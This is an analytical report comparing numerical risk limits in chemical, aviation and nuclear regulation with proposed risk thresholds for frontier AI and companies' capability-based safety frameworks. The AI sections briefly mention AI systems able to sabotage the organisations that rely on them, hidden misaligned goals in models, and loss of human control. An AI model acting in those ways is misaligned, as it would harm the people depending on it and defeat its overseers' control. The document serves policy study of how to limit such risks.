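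The benchmark gives little reason to think that a regulator could avoid these problems by choosing one accident and calculating how far it reaches, as Germany does, without also prescribing the details. Teams' estimates of the lethal distance for the pressurised tank varied by a factor of almost seven, compared with a factor of two for the 10⁻⁶ contour. Lauridsen and colleagues concluded that results could differ more between teams than between types of method. Germany's standard hole, weather and outflow formula would have removed much of this variation.

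The seventh team, which counted barriers instead of using probabilities, ranked the dangers differently from the other six. It placed the sudden rupture of a lorry's tank among the most likely accidents, while all six others placed it among the least likely. It also placed a break at the ship's unloading arm among the least likely, while four of the six placed it among the most likely. Its method treated every barrier as equal, however often that barrier might fail. The other six agreed quite well on which accidents were likely and which were rare, so risk calculations may be more trustworthy for deciding what to fix first than for checking a plant against a limit.

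The exercise covered only one ammonia store, which the teams knew less well than consultants normally would, so the results cannot show how much risk estimates vary for every plant. They do show that a European limit of 10⁻⁶ would not by itself have given Europeans equal protection. The Joint Research Centre later worked on common scenarios and data, addressing the larger problem of differing estimates first, as the Dutch did with their prescribed method.

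### The invented plant under each regime

The tank from the first section exposes each of 100 villagers to a yearly risk of death of 4 × 10⁻⁷, and an accident that kills 40 of them has a frequency of 10⁻⁶ a year. The German method also requires the type of gas and the distance to the village, so in the table the gas is assumed to be chlorine and the village to lie within 500 metres of the tank.

| Regime | Risk to one villager | Forty deaths at once | Verdict |
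|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 2.5 times below the limit | 1.6 times above the group-risk line | Allowed, but the authority must justify the group risk |
| Great Britain | 2.5 times below the broadly acceptable level | 250 times below a line with a slope of −1 through HSE's point | Allowed, and inspectors would probably ask for nothing more |
| United States | 1.25 times below the nuclear safety goal | No criterion | Allowed, since no federal limit covers chemical plants |
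| China | 1.3 times above the limit for a new plant, 7.5 times below the limit for an existing one | Depends on where the line lies between the Dutch and British criteria | New plant refused, existing plant may stay |
| Germany | Not calculated | Not calculated | Too close for new homes, though the village may stay |
| France | No limit | "Disastrous" and very improbable: "no 1" | New plant refused, existing plant must propose improvements |

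France ignores wind direction, so it classifies the accident by the frequency of the tank failure, 10⁻⁵ a year, rather than the 10⁻⁶ at which gas reaches the village. That frequency lies exactly between classes D and E, and an operator in doubt must choose the less favourable class, D. The accident counts as "disastrous" because more than ten people live where the gas would kill at least 5% of those exposed. If the tank were slightly more reliable, the accident would be in class E, and the prefect could accept a new plant with extra safeguards.

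Several entries are only illustrative. The line through HSE's point is not British policy, the American goal applies only to reactors, and the current Dutch Act no longer prescribes the group-risk line. The distance in the German entry was an added assumption, and a village slightly more than 500 metres away might have passed if the expert had chosen the smallest usual leak. Individual risk can be compared directly with the Dutch, British and Chinese figures because all three cover chemical plants.

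The Dutch and British rows fit Ale's finding, since the plant may operate in both countries despite the 400-fold gap between their ways of judging the 40 deaths. In France and China, a company could not build the plant beside the village.

All of these verdicts assume that the failure rate of the tank is known. The Danish agency's statement that teams can differ by a factor of 100 comes from ASSURANCE. If the tank fails 100 times as often, a villager's risk is 4 × 10⁻⁵ a year, which is 40 times the Dutch limit and 13 times the Chinese limit for an existing plant. On the French grid, the accident moves from "no 1" to "no 3". The German distance would stay the same, because its calculation does not include the frequency of the leak.

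## Civil aviation and nuclear safety: numbers shared across borders

American and European aviation authorities apply the same limit when they certify a new airliner. A system failure that would normally destroy the aircraft must have a probability of no more than about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. Many of the governments that share this limit have never agreed on how far homes should be from a chlorine tank. Nuclear regulators also share figures for severe reactor accidents, but these are only advisory, and the international treaty on nuclear safety sets no numerical limit.

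### Where one in a billion came from

The figure goes back to Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France developed in the 1960s. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration in the United States, explains how the British authority arrived at it:

1. Severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, a rate of 10⁻⁶ an hour.
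2. About a tenth of them resulted from the design of the aircraft's systems, so the systems of a new aircraft should together cause fewer than 10⁻⁷ an hour.
3. Adding up every possible failure to check this total was impractical. The authority therefore assumed that an airliner has at most 100 failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share: 10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹.

The tenth was a rough estimate, and the hundred was an assumption. The calculation starts from the accident rate that aviation already had, so it is not based on a judgment about how much risk a passenger ought to accept. The Dutch and Chinese limits, by contrast, refer to the death rate of the healthiest age group.

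The American guidance sets a ceiling for each level of severity:

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Passengers feel some discomfort | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Safety margins fall significantly, and some people may be injured | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | A few people suffer serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Many people die, normally with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

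Like Farmer's curve, the scale applies to each failure condition separately. Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 aircraft of one type and each flies 50,000 hours. A catastrophic condition that just meets the ceiling would occur an average of 5 × 10⁷ × 10⁻⁹ = 0.05 times over the life of the fleet, so it would probably never happen. But if the type had 100 such conditions, the fleet would suffer five accidents on average. The FAA warns that its figures are not goals for the accident rate. It has kept them since Concorde because airliners' safety in service has been acceptable.

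### Rules that back up the number

The American regulation requires a catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable". The 10⁻⁹ figure, which expresses that phrase as a probability, appears only in guidance that manufacturers need not follow. Meeting the figure is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

The regulation also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. Since 2024 it has set separate requirements for pairs of failures in which one can stay hidden for more than one flight. In an example from the FAA, a hidden fault occurs at a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ an hour and can go unnoticed for 1,000 hours, so the probability that it is present can reach 4 × 10⁻³. A second fault, catastrophic if the first is present, occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁷ an hour. The combination has a probability of 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ an hour, which is under the ceiling. The design still doesn't comply,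 because the probability that the hidden fault is present may not exceed 10⁻³.

The FAA exempts jammed flight controls and certain evacuation equipment from the scale because it found no practical way to calculate how likely those failures are. It relies on specific design requirements for them. Complex software has too many possible states for anyone to test them all, so the FAA accepts a controlled development process instead of a calculated probability. The worse a malfunction would be, the stricter that process must be.

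The FAA also does not think it feasible to calculate how often pilots and mechanics make mistakes. If a warning is clear and the workload reasonable, the analyst may assume that they will respond correctly. The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, showed how much can depend on that assumption. In both, a flight control system acted on false readings from one sensor and repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The crashes killed 346 people. Boeing had not classified a malfunction of this system as catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. The 10⁻⁹ ceiling and the ban on single failures apply only to failures judged catastrophic, so neither applied to this one.

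### Why aviation authorities agreed

The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982. Later that decade it aligned its requirements with those of the Joint Aviation Authorities, a group of European regulators whose work the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has since taken over. At a 1992 conference in Toronto, the two sides set out to harmonise their certification rules more widely. FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the regulation that completed this part of the work, explains how both sides would benefit.

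Manufacturers sell the same airliner all over the world. A company with an American certificate usually asks EASA to validate it. Where the two sets of rules differ, the company must meet both or obtain an exemption, which costs money without giving it anything more to sell. When the FAA proposed its revised rule in December 2022, almost every organisation that commented, including Boeing, Airbus and the regulators of Canada and Brazil, wanted it to match the European one more closely. The FAA rewrote much of the proposal accordingly.

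A chemical plant stays in the country that licensed it, so no company has to satisfy both Dutch and German planners with the same tank. DNV's consultant had no figure for what national differences cost the trade in dangerous goods, whereas aircraft manufacturers could point to the duplicate paperwork caused by differing national rules.

Harmonisation limited what each authority could do alone. The FAA had wanted a binding cap of one in 1,000 on nearly all significant hidden failures, but moved the cap to guidance for most of them to match the European rule. Canada's regulator proposed classing any failure that kills someone as catastrophic. The FAA refused, partly because its definition would then have differed from EASA's. Harmonisation was also slow. A joint working group recommended the latest criteria in 2010, EASA adopted them in 2020 and the FAA followed in 2024, with a few differences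 that it does not expect to raise certification costs.

Accident records made it easier to trust a shared number. According to EASA's *Annual Safety Review 2025* (2025), operators in the European Union made over 7.7 million flights in 2024, and three people died in three fatal accidents in Europe. If a flight lasts two hours on average, that is about 15 million hours a year. At the ceiling of 10⁻⁷ for all systems together, European operators would have about 1.5 catastrophic system failures a year, so a few years of records are enough to show whether the total is far too high. Regulators cannot use the records to check any single estimate, since a condition at 10⁻⁹ would appear about once in 65 years. Chemical regulators cannot check even the total for their worst accidents.

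Authorities also share an interest in keeping passengers' trust, because people who lose confidence in an aircraft type may avoid it whichever airline flies it. After the crash in Ethiopia, regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX within days, including many in countries where the aircraft had never crashed.

EASA plans to apply the 10⁻⁹ limit to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. These aircraft have almost no accident record, and nobody knows whether 100 is a sensible number of failure conditions to assume for them. For air taxis, the shared number is based on aviation's general experience rather than on evidence about the aircraft themselves.

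Railways reached a similar figure for a similar reason. The European Train Control System lets trains cross borders without changing locomotive or driver, so national railways needed one safety target for it. The railways disputed the early proposals, and Knochenhauer and colleagues report that a working group then asked experts from the German and French railways for independent studies.

The national traditions differed here too. A German principle starts from the yearly risk of death from natural causes among children aged 5 to 15, which it puts at 2 × 10⁻⁴. It assumes that a person uses 20 technical systems, each of which may add 5% to that risk. The result is 10⁻⁵ a year, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ an hour. Drafts based on the British ALARP principle contained almost the same hourly figure. The French principle asks only that a new system be at least as safe as a comparable existing one. Germany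 thus uses a probability of death for trains, although its planners refuse one for chemical plants. (The resemblance to the aviation figure is partly a coincidence, since one counts deaths per person and the other failures per aircraft.)

### Keeping aircraft apart

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets standards for air traffic, including a target level of safety for collisions between aircraft on their routes. The target is 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour for each of the along-track, sideways and vertical dimensions. The total is 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, or 1.5% of the accident rate in the Concorde calculation.

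Planners use the target to decide how closely aircraft may fly. An invented route shows the principle. Suppose an aircraft passes another on the next level twice an hour, the tracks overlap exactly in 5% of these encounters, and the probability that the two have lost their vertical separation at that moment is 2 × 10⁻⁸. The risk in the vertical dimension is

2 × 0.05 × 2 × 10⁻⁸ = 2 × 10⁻⁹ an hour,

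which meets the target. If traffic tripled, the risk would be 6 × 10⁻⁹ and the route would fail. The states that share it would then have to space aircraft further apart or require instruments that hold height more accurately.

A common figure is particularly useful over an ocean, where an aircraft passes from one state's controllers to another's. In the late 1990s the states responsible for the North Atlantic cut the required vertical separation between aircraft at cruising heights from 2,000 feet to 1,000, after monitoring how accurately aircraft kept their height.

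Collisions are too rare to show whether a route meets the target, so air traffic services count losses of separation, where two aircraft come closer than the rules allow. A working paper published by ICAO reports 966 losses in 24.4 million instrument flights handled by 31 service providers in 2022, about four per 100,000 flights. It adds that such a low count can give a false impression of how resilient the system is. *Air Navigation Safety Performance* (2026), from CANSO, the providers' international association, also concludes that counts of this kind are becoming less able to show that risk is under control. The target therefore depends on a model, as a reactor's core damage frequency does.

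### Common advice on reactors, different national goals

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), proposed targets for severe reactor accidents, and the IAEA included them in a safety guide that does not bind governments. According to Berg, the targets for an existing plant are core damage at most once in 10,000 years and a large release of radioactivity at most once in 100,000 years. For future plants, both frequencies are ten times lower.

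Many regulators use something close to these figures. Berg lists values for the Netherlands and Finland, and Kim and Kim (2018), in *Analysis of different quantitative safety goals for nuclear power plants*, give others:

| Source of the goal | Core damage, per year | Large release, per year |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA advice, existing plants | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| IAEA advice, new plants | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |
| United States | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵, early releases only |
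| South Korea | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵, early releases only |
| Netherlands | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶, early releases only |
| Finland | 10⁻⁵, new plants | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Canada | No figure listed | 10⁻⁶ |
| Sweden | No figure listed | 10⁻⁷ |

The figures for core damage agree well, but those for releases differ by a factor of 100. Part of that difference comes from definitions. Knochenhauer and colleagues found that countries defined an unacceptable release in very different ways and had no common definition of severe core damage. Finland, Sweden and Canada count a release as large if it contains more than 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137, an isotope that can make land uninhabitable for decades. The United States and South Korea instead count releases that occur before people can evacuate, because their goals concern deaths.

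Kim and Kim simulated a release of 100 terabecquerels of caesium from a 1,400-megawatt reactor. The release caused almost no immediate illness, and most of the surrounding land stayed below the dose at which American guidance recommends shelter or evacuation. With ten times as much caesium, several areas exceeded that dose. A Swedish regulator can therefore object to an accident that has little effect on whether a plant meets the American safety goals.

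The same rule can produce different limits in different countries. South Korea copied the American principle that a reactor may add at most 0.1% to the risk of death people already face. Because the two populations die of accidents and cancer at different rates, the cap on cancer deaths is about 10⁻⁶ a year in South Korea and 2 × 10⁻⁶ in the United States. Kim and Kim calculate that a plant just meeting the goals for core damage and early release would satisfy both countries' caps. They assume that an early release would kill 3% of the people within a mile and that core damage would give 0.4% of those within 10 miles a fatal cancer.

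Berg considers national criteria largely comparable in the level of safety they describe. That is fair for core damage, but comparable criteria are weak evidence that regulators would accept each other's plants. Regulators abroad start from an airliner's existing certificate when deciding whether to approve it, whereas each country does its own licensing of reactors. Similar targets did not prevent Hitachi-GE's long dispute in Britain over its spent fuel pool, because the dispute was about good engineering practice.

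### A treaty without a number

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, commits its members to general duties, such as assessing a plant's safety before they build it and throughout its life. It sets no tolerable frequency for any accident and no penalty for countries that fail to meet these duties. Its main instrument is peer review, in which governments report on their reactors every three years and the other members question them. Kim and Kim took some of their figures from the reports of Canada and Sweden, so the Convention helps make national goals visible, though it does not align them.

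After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Switzerland proposed a treaty amendment that would have required new plants to be designed to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that cause long-term contamination of land far beyond the site. The same objectives would have applied to existing plants when their owners looked for improvements. The proposal set no probability limit, but it would have turned a safety objective into a treaty obligation for reactors already running.

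That was the main difficulty, because containment buildings are hard to change once they exist, and countries with many old reactors would have faced most of the cost. The United States was among the opponents. A diplomatic conference in Vienna in February 2015 could not agree on the amendment and adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead. The Declaration sets much the same objective for new plants. For existing plants, it calls for regular assessments and "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements. It is not legally binding.

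The governments therefore agreed that reactors should avoid releases that force people to leave their land for years. Finland and Sweden use frequencies of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁷, respectively, for a similar goal, and the Declaration lets other countries choose a figure or none. The negotiations over old plants resemble the earlier choice in Europe and China to treat existing chemical sites less strictly than new ones. A numerical limit would probably have made agreement even harder, because it would have shown which reactors fell short.

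### Dose limits

Radiation protection has come closer to worldwide limits than any other part of nuclear safety. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent body of scientists, recommends a limit of 1 mSv a year for members of the public. For workers it recommends an average of 20 mSv a year over five years, with no more than 50 mSv in any one year. The IAEA's safety standards use these figures. A 2013 European Union directive makes limits of 20 mSv for workers and 1 mSv for the public binding on every member state.

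Dose limits are easier to agree on partly because employers can measure doses. A worker wears a badge that records the exposure, so an inspector can read the total without estimating how often a tank fails. The limits also come from one scientific body and rest on one model of the risk, and governments adopted the limits and the model together.

The American limit for workers, 50 mSv a year, comes from the commission's recommendations of 1977, when it put the risk of a fatal cancer at a little over 1% per sievert. At that rate, a worker who received the full 50 mSv ran a yearly risk of about 6 × 10⁻⁴. New studies of the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki suggested a much higher risk, and in 1990 the commission raised its estimate for workers to 4% per sievert. This put the risk from 50 mSv at 2 × 10⁻³, so the commission lowered its limit to an average of 20 mSv a year, which carries a risk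 of 8 × 10⁻⁴.

The NRC completed a major revision of its rules in 1991 without adopting the lower limit. In 2012 its staff recommended moving to 20 mSv, and the commissioners declined. Few American workers received more than 20 mSv, because the ALARA duty had already reduced doses. A lower limit would have cost some employers money, for example in industrial radiography, where workers use radioactive sources to inspect welds. The commissioners did not think the gain in safety justified the cost. The NRC abandoned the remaining work on the subject in 2016.

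The NRC's 2026 proposal would remove ALARA, which this reasoning depended on. It would also let some workers receive up to 250 mSv over five years, two and a half times the international maximum.

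## Numerical risk thresholds proposed for frontier AI

Proposed limits on the risk from frontier AI range from one in ten a year, for damage to critical infrastructure, to one in a billion a year, for human extinction. These figures conflict less than they seem to because they concern different harms. Neither has legal force. The companies that build the models mostly use limits that describe what a model can do but not how likely it is to cause harm.

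### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold is a probability and severity of harm above which a model is too dangerous. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give the example of a limit on how much a model may raise the probability that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of economic damage. They don't specify the increase in probability or the amount of damage, and they argue that regulators have the best claim to set both.

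Under a capability threshold, a company must add safeguards if its model has a specified ability, such as giving useful instructions for making a biological weapon. Some laws also use a compute threshold, which is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only to identify models that need a closer look.

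Proponents of risk thresholds think they are better in principle than capability thresholds, because society cares about harm and a capability is only a rough proxy for it. A probability of death or damage also lets regulators compare different dangers. If a company sets one capability threshold for hacking and another for biology, it may unknowingly accept far more risk from one than from the other. A limit fixed in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after testing a model, that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

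Nobody can yet reliably estimate the risk that a numerical threshold would limit. A company can test whether its model answers questions about toxins, but to estimate the probability of an attack, it would also have to know how many people want to carry one out, what skills they have and how well society is prepared. Intelligence agencies know some of this, while the companies know how people use their models.

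Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using one kind of threshold to set the other:

1. A regulator or company chooses a tolerable probability of a given harm.
2. Analysts build a risk model, which traces the steps from a model's abilities to that harm.
3. They find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit, and this becomes the capability threshold.

From then on, the company mainly tests for the ability. American nuclear regulators likewise use core damage frequency as a stand-in for deaths, but they had studies of how radiation spreads to connect the two. For AI, that connection still depends mostly on expert judgement. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform decisions without settling them, which in other industries would make their threshold a risk goal rather than a risk limit. A company whose estimate exceeded the threshold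 might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests.

A capability threshold is like the 25-millimetre hole that German planners assume at a chlorine plant, in that whoever chose it must have had some idea of what was likely. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm and seldom asked how probable that harm was. They warn that this can make thresholds too strict, since an alarming ability may do little damage if attackers cannot get access to the model. Thresholds set this way could equally be too lax, and nobody can tell which without estimating how probable the harm is.

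### One in ten for critical infrastructure

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, most of whom work at the research group SaferAI, propose that each developer state a risk tolerance, ideally as a probability multiplied by a severity per year. Because the severity of many AI harms is hard to quantify, they would for now accept a described scenario with a probability attached. Their example is "no more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

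They offer the number as an illustration and do not derive it. It is 500 times the frequency above which Britain's HSE considers an accident with 50 deaths intolerable, though damage to infrastructure need not kill anyone. They borrow the form of the limit from other industries, along with the idea that a public authority should set it. As a precedent, they cite aviation's ceiling of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which they convert to one event in about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

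The framework then turns the tolerance into things a company can measure. One indicator, such as a model's score on a hacking test, tracks the danger, and another tracks how well the safeguards work. The tolerance and the danger together determine how strong the safeguards must be. Suppose a regulator tolerates a 1% yearly chance of a certain attack, and a model with a given test score would create a 5% chance without safeguards. The safeguards must then prevent at least four in five attacks. If a more capable model would create a 20% chance, they must prevent at least 19 in 20.

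Campos and colleagues add that a developer whose risk tolerance differs substantially from the norms of other industries should justify the difference. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies on this point among many others, and one company scored 0%.

### One in a billion for extinction

Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, derives a limit from nuclear power in the press article *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025). He reasons that if people accept a one in ten million chance of a meltdown each year, the acceptable yearly chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow.

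Russell's starting point is far stricter than the usual benchmark for core damage at existing reactors, 10⁻⁴ a year, and matches Sweden's goal for large releases. If he had made the same reduction from 10⁻⁴, his limit would have been between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶.

Russell would require extinction to be only 10 to 100 times rarer than a meltdown, a very mild reduction for an event that would kill about eight billion people. If the line 0.01/N, where N is the number of deaths, were extended from HSE's criterion to eight billion deaths, it would allow such an event at a frequency of about 10⁻¹² a year. The Dutch group-risk line would allow it at about 2 × 10⁻²³. These lines were designed for chemical plants, and no analyst could show that anything met either figure. They also count only people alive at the time of the accident, whereas extinction would prevent all later generations from existing.

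Russell's last step compares the limit with the actual risk, and his ratio implies a risk of about one in 1,000 a year. The article also reports some industry leaders' estimates of the chance of catastrophe: 10% from Sundar Pichai of Google, 20% from Elon Musk and 25% from Dario Amodei of Anthropic. These estimates cover no stated period. A 10% chance spread over a century is about one in 1,000 a year, which matches Russell's ratio, but spread over ten years it is about 1% a year, which would make the ratio ten times higher. Even if the derivation started from 10⁻⁴, a risk of one in 1,000 a year would be 100 to 1,000 times the limit, so doubts about the derivation matter less than doubts about the leaders' estimates.

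Those estimates are opinions, and no one calculated them from a list of accident sequences. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that inside a laboratory, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, and that almost nobody would tolerate that risk from a plane, a drug or a reactor. The American nuclear goals compare the mean estimate with the objective, so uncertainty would not be much of an excuse under them. An analyst who is 90% sure that a technology is harmless, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it will probably kill everyone, has a mean estimate above 5%.

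In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei calls the idea of a fixed probability of disaster "fundamentally the wrong way to look at the situation", because the risk depends on how people build and govern AI. The same is true of a nuclear reactor, where a numerical limit applies to the risk that remains after the builders have made their choices.

| Proposal | Harm | Highest probability | Period | Precedent |
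|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koessler and colleagues, example | Criminals use a model to cause a set amount of damage | An increase of a set number of percentage points | 12 months suggested | Practice in several industries |
| Campos and colleagues, example | Someone uses a model to damage critical infrastructure | 10% | A year | Aviation and nuclear power, for the form only |
| Russell | Human extinction | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ | A year | A reactor meltdown at 10⁻⁷ |

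Copying from other industries would not settle a risk limit for frontier AI. According to Koessler and colleagues, most regulators have borrowed their limits from each other, and many ended up with one in a million a year for individual risk. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, however, the limits they found range from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ a year. They think AI may need its own cost-benefit analysis, though few regulators have done such an analysis. Shipping regulators attempted one by taking the ratio of benefits to deaths in aviation, measuring benefit by company revenue, and applying that ratio to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI because it can leave out much of the value of scientific advances.

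### What the number would apply to

A limit of 10% a year allows more total risk if it applies to each company than if it applies to the whole industry. If ten developers each ran a 10% yearly risk of enabling a serious attack, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one attack would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65% a year. Campos and colleagues define the tolerance as the total risk that society accepts from AI systems, so somebody would have to divide it among the developers, as the Dutch committee on flood defences divided a national total among sites.

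Limits can also differ in how many kinds of accident they cover. According to Koessler and colleagues, American rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. The regulator replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million, close to their sum. An AI limit that covered only biological attacks should therefore be lower than one that also covered cyberattacks and loss of control.

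They suggest counting harm anywhere in the world, since the companies sell their services globally. A twelve-month period would suit the business calendar but could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. They would count direct harm from users and attackers, but might exclude indirect effects such as lost jobs.

The hardest choice is what to include in the baseline. Criminals already attack hospitals without AI, so it makes sense to count only the attacks that a model adds. But a company could also include its competitors' models in the baseline and argue that its own adds little, because attackers would use another. Koessler and colleagues warned in 2024 that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

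Anthropic has since changed its policy for a related reason. In earlier versions, it promised to reduce the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer includes that promise, because Anthropic argues that if careful companies paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic does promise to delay its work if it has a significant lead in highly capable models and cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained. If an argument about competitors plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and a separate trust that oversees the company must approve the analysis. Anthropic must also admit when a model's total risk is high, even if its own contribution is small. These rules make the reasoning Koessler and colleagues feared more visible, but they do not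 forbid it.

### What companies have committed to

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish thresholds above which they would consider a severe risk intolerable unless they had adequately reduced it. They could define the thresholds by a model's abilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or other factors, so they could state a probability but did not have to.

Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code calls on signatories to model systemic risks, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). But it sets no tolerable probability, and each signatory decides what it will accept. The Act itself requires measures to be proportionate to the risks and to take account of their severity and probability.

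Anthropic's policy has thresholds in four areas:

- help for people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons
- help for well-funded teams that want to develop new ones
- AI systems with enough access and autonomy to sabotage the organisations that rely on them
- automation of AI research.

Some of these thresholds contain numbers, but the numbers describe abilities. A model crosses the second threshold if it can replace one of a few hundred leading specialists in work on a weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19. One way to cross the fourth is for AI to have plausibly doubled the speed of AI progress.

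At the thresholds for weapons, the policy recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe, but it gives no figure for that probability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, likewise argues without a figure that severe hidden misalignment, meaning goals that conflict with what the developers intended, is "very unlikely" to be present throughout its models' behaviour. Readers could take "very unlikely" to mean one in 20 or one in 10,000, and there is no published tolerance to compare it with.

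OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and sets two levels, High and Critical. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI must secure a model at the High level before deployment. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. This means Astra, with suitable tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The definition of the Critical level doesn't include the chance that anyone will use this ability in an attack.

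OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is also vague about when safeguards are good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, found it very unclear what level of assurance against misuse would suffice. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a new version was on the way. A separate document from May 2026 on how OpenAI meets European and Californian rules (OpenAI, 2026) keeps the existing framework as its foundation.

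| Document | Form of the threshold | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | The company chooses | Optional |
| EU code of practice | The company sets its own criteria | No figure |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Abilities in four areas | No figure, but attacks must not become "significantly more likely" |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Two levels of ability in three areas | No figure |
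| Google DeepMind, 2024 version | Abilities, as Koessler and colleagues classify it | No figure |

Eleven other companies have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and these have influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. AI rules have thus started with companies rather than governments, unlike those for other dangerous technologies. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* found that in nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicines, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk and developers have to show that they meet it.

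The companies' most recent proposals would give outsiders a larger role but still set no probability limit. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei called in November 2026 for a law that would require companies to assess risks before training a new model and let regulators block a model whose risk they judged unacceptable. If a law left "unacceptable" undefined, regulators would have to decide what it meant, much as the American Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had to do with "adequate protection".

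OpenAI has proposed that leading developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Developers could compare perplexity across companies more easily than a probability of catastrophe. But OpenAI concedes that a score for intelligence does not show whether people can control the model.

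### The case against borrowing from reactors and airliners

The UK AI Security Institute and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, put the analogy to experts at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Participants included people from the nuclear and aviation industries, Google DeepMind, Meta, SaferAI and the European Union's AI Office. The OECD's summary of the discussion, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, reports two main objections to a figure like aviation's 10⁻⁹. AI systems are new and keep changing, so there is little data on past incidents. They are also general-purpose, so it is hard to foresee what people will do with them.

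Some participants replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss thresholds. History supports them, since American regulatory staff proposed a numerical limit two years before the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Critics disputed the study's figures, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected some of its findings in 1979. The study had nevertheless identified runs of small failures as a larger danger than the dramatic breakdowns that regulators worried about, and such a run led to the accident at Three Mile Island.

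The same history gives less support for a binding limit, because the Commission set its goals only in 1986 and they did not replace its older rules. The precedent justifies calculating risk early, but not relying on the first results. Aviation is an even weaker precedent because it had an accident record to start from.

The second objection concerns responsibility as well as prediction. An electricity company is not responsible for everything people do with electricity. Koessler and colleagues accept this but think risk thresholds should be given a clear scope rather than abandoned. They would apply them first to single events that cause large-scale harm, especially where no other company stands between the developer and the user. This would exclude most everyday uses but still include attacks by terrorists and hostile states, which the American nuclear goals leave out.

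Participants in Paris also warned that a precise number can hide the value judgements behind it. But a company that releases a model has already made such a judgement, and publishing a figure at least lets others dispute it. A company with a limit to meet also has a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that a company ask separate assessors about separate steps, such as obtaining a pathogen and releasing it, so that no assessor can steer the total. This makes deliberate manipulation harder but does not prevent honest errors, such as the guessed frequencies in the European ammonia benchmark.

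Touzet and colleagues question whether other industries rely on probabilities as much as the analogy implies. They reviewed nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that each combines probabilities with fixed requirements that must hold whatever the estimated probability, like the aviation rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. They want the same for AI but consider it difficult, because engineers design an aircraft part by part and know what each part does, whereas AI developers poorly understand the inner workings of the models they train. They therefore call for research into AI systems with provable safety properties.

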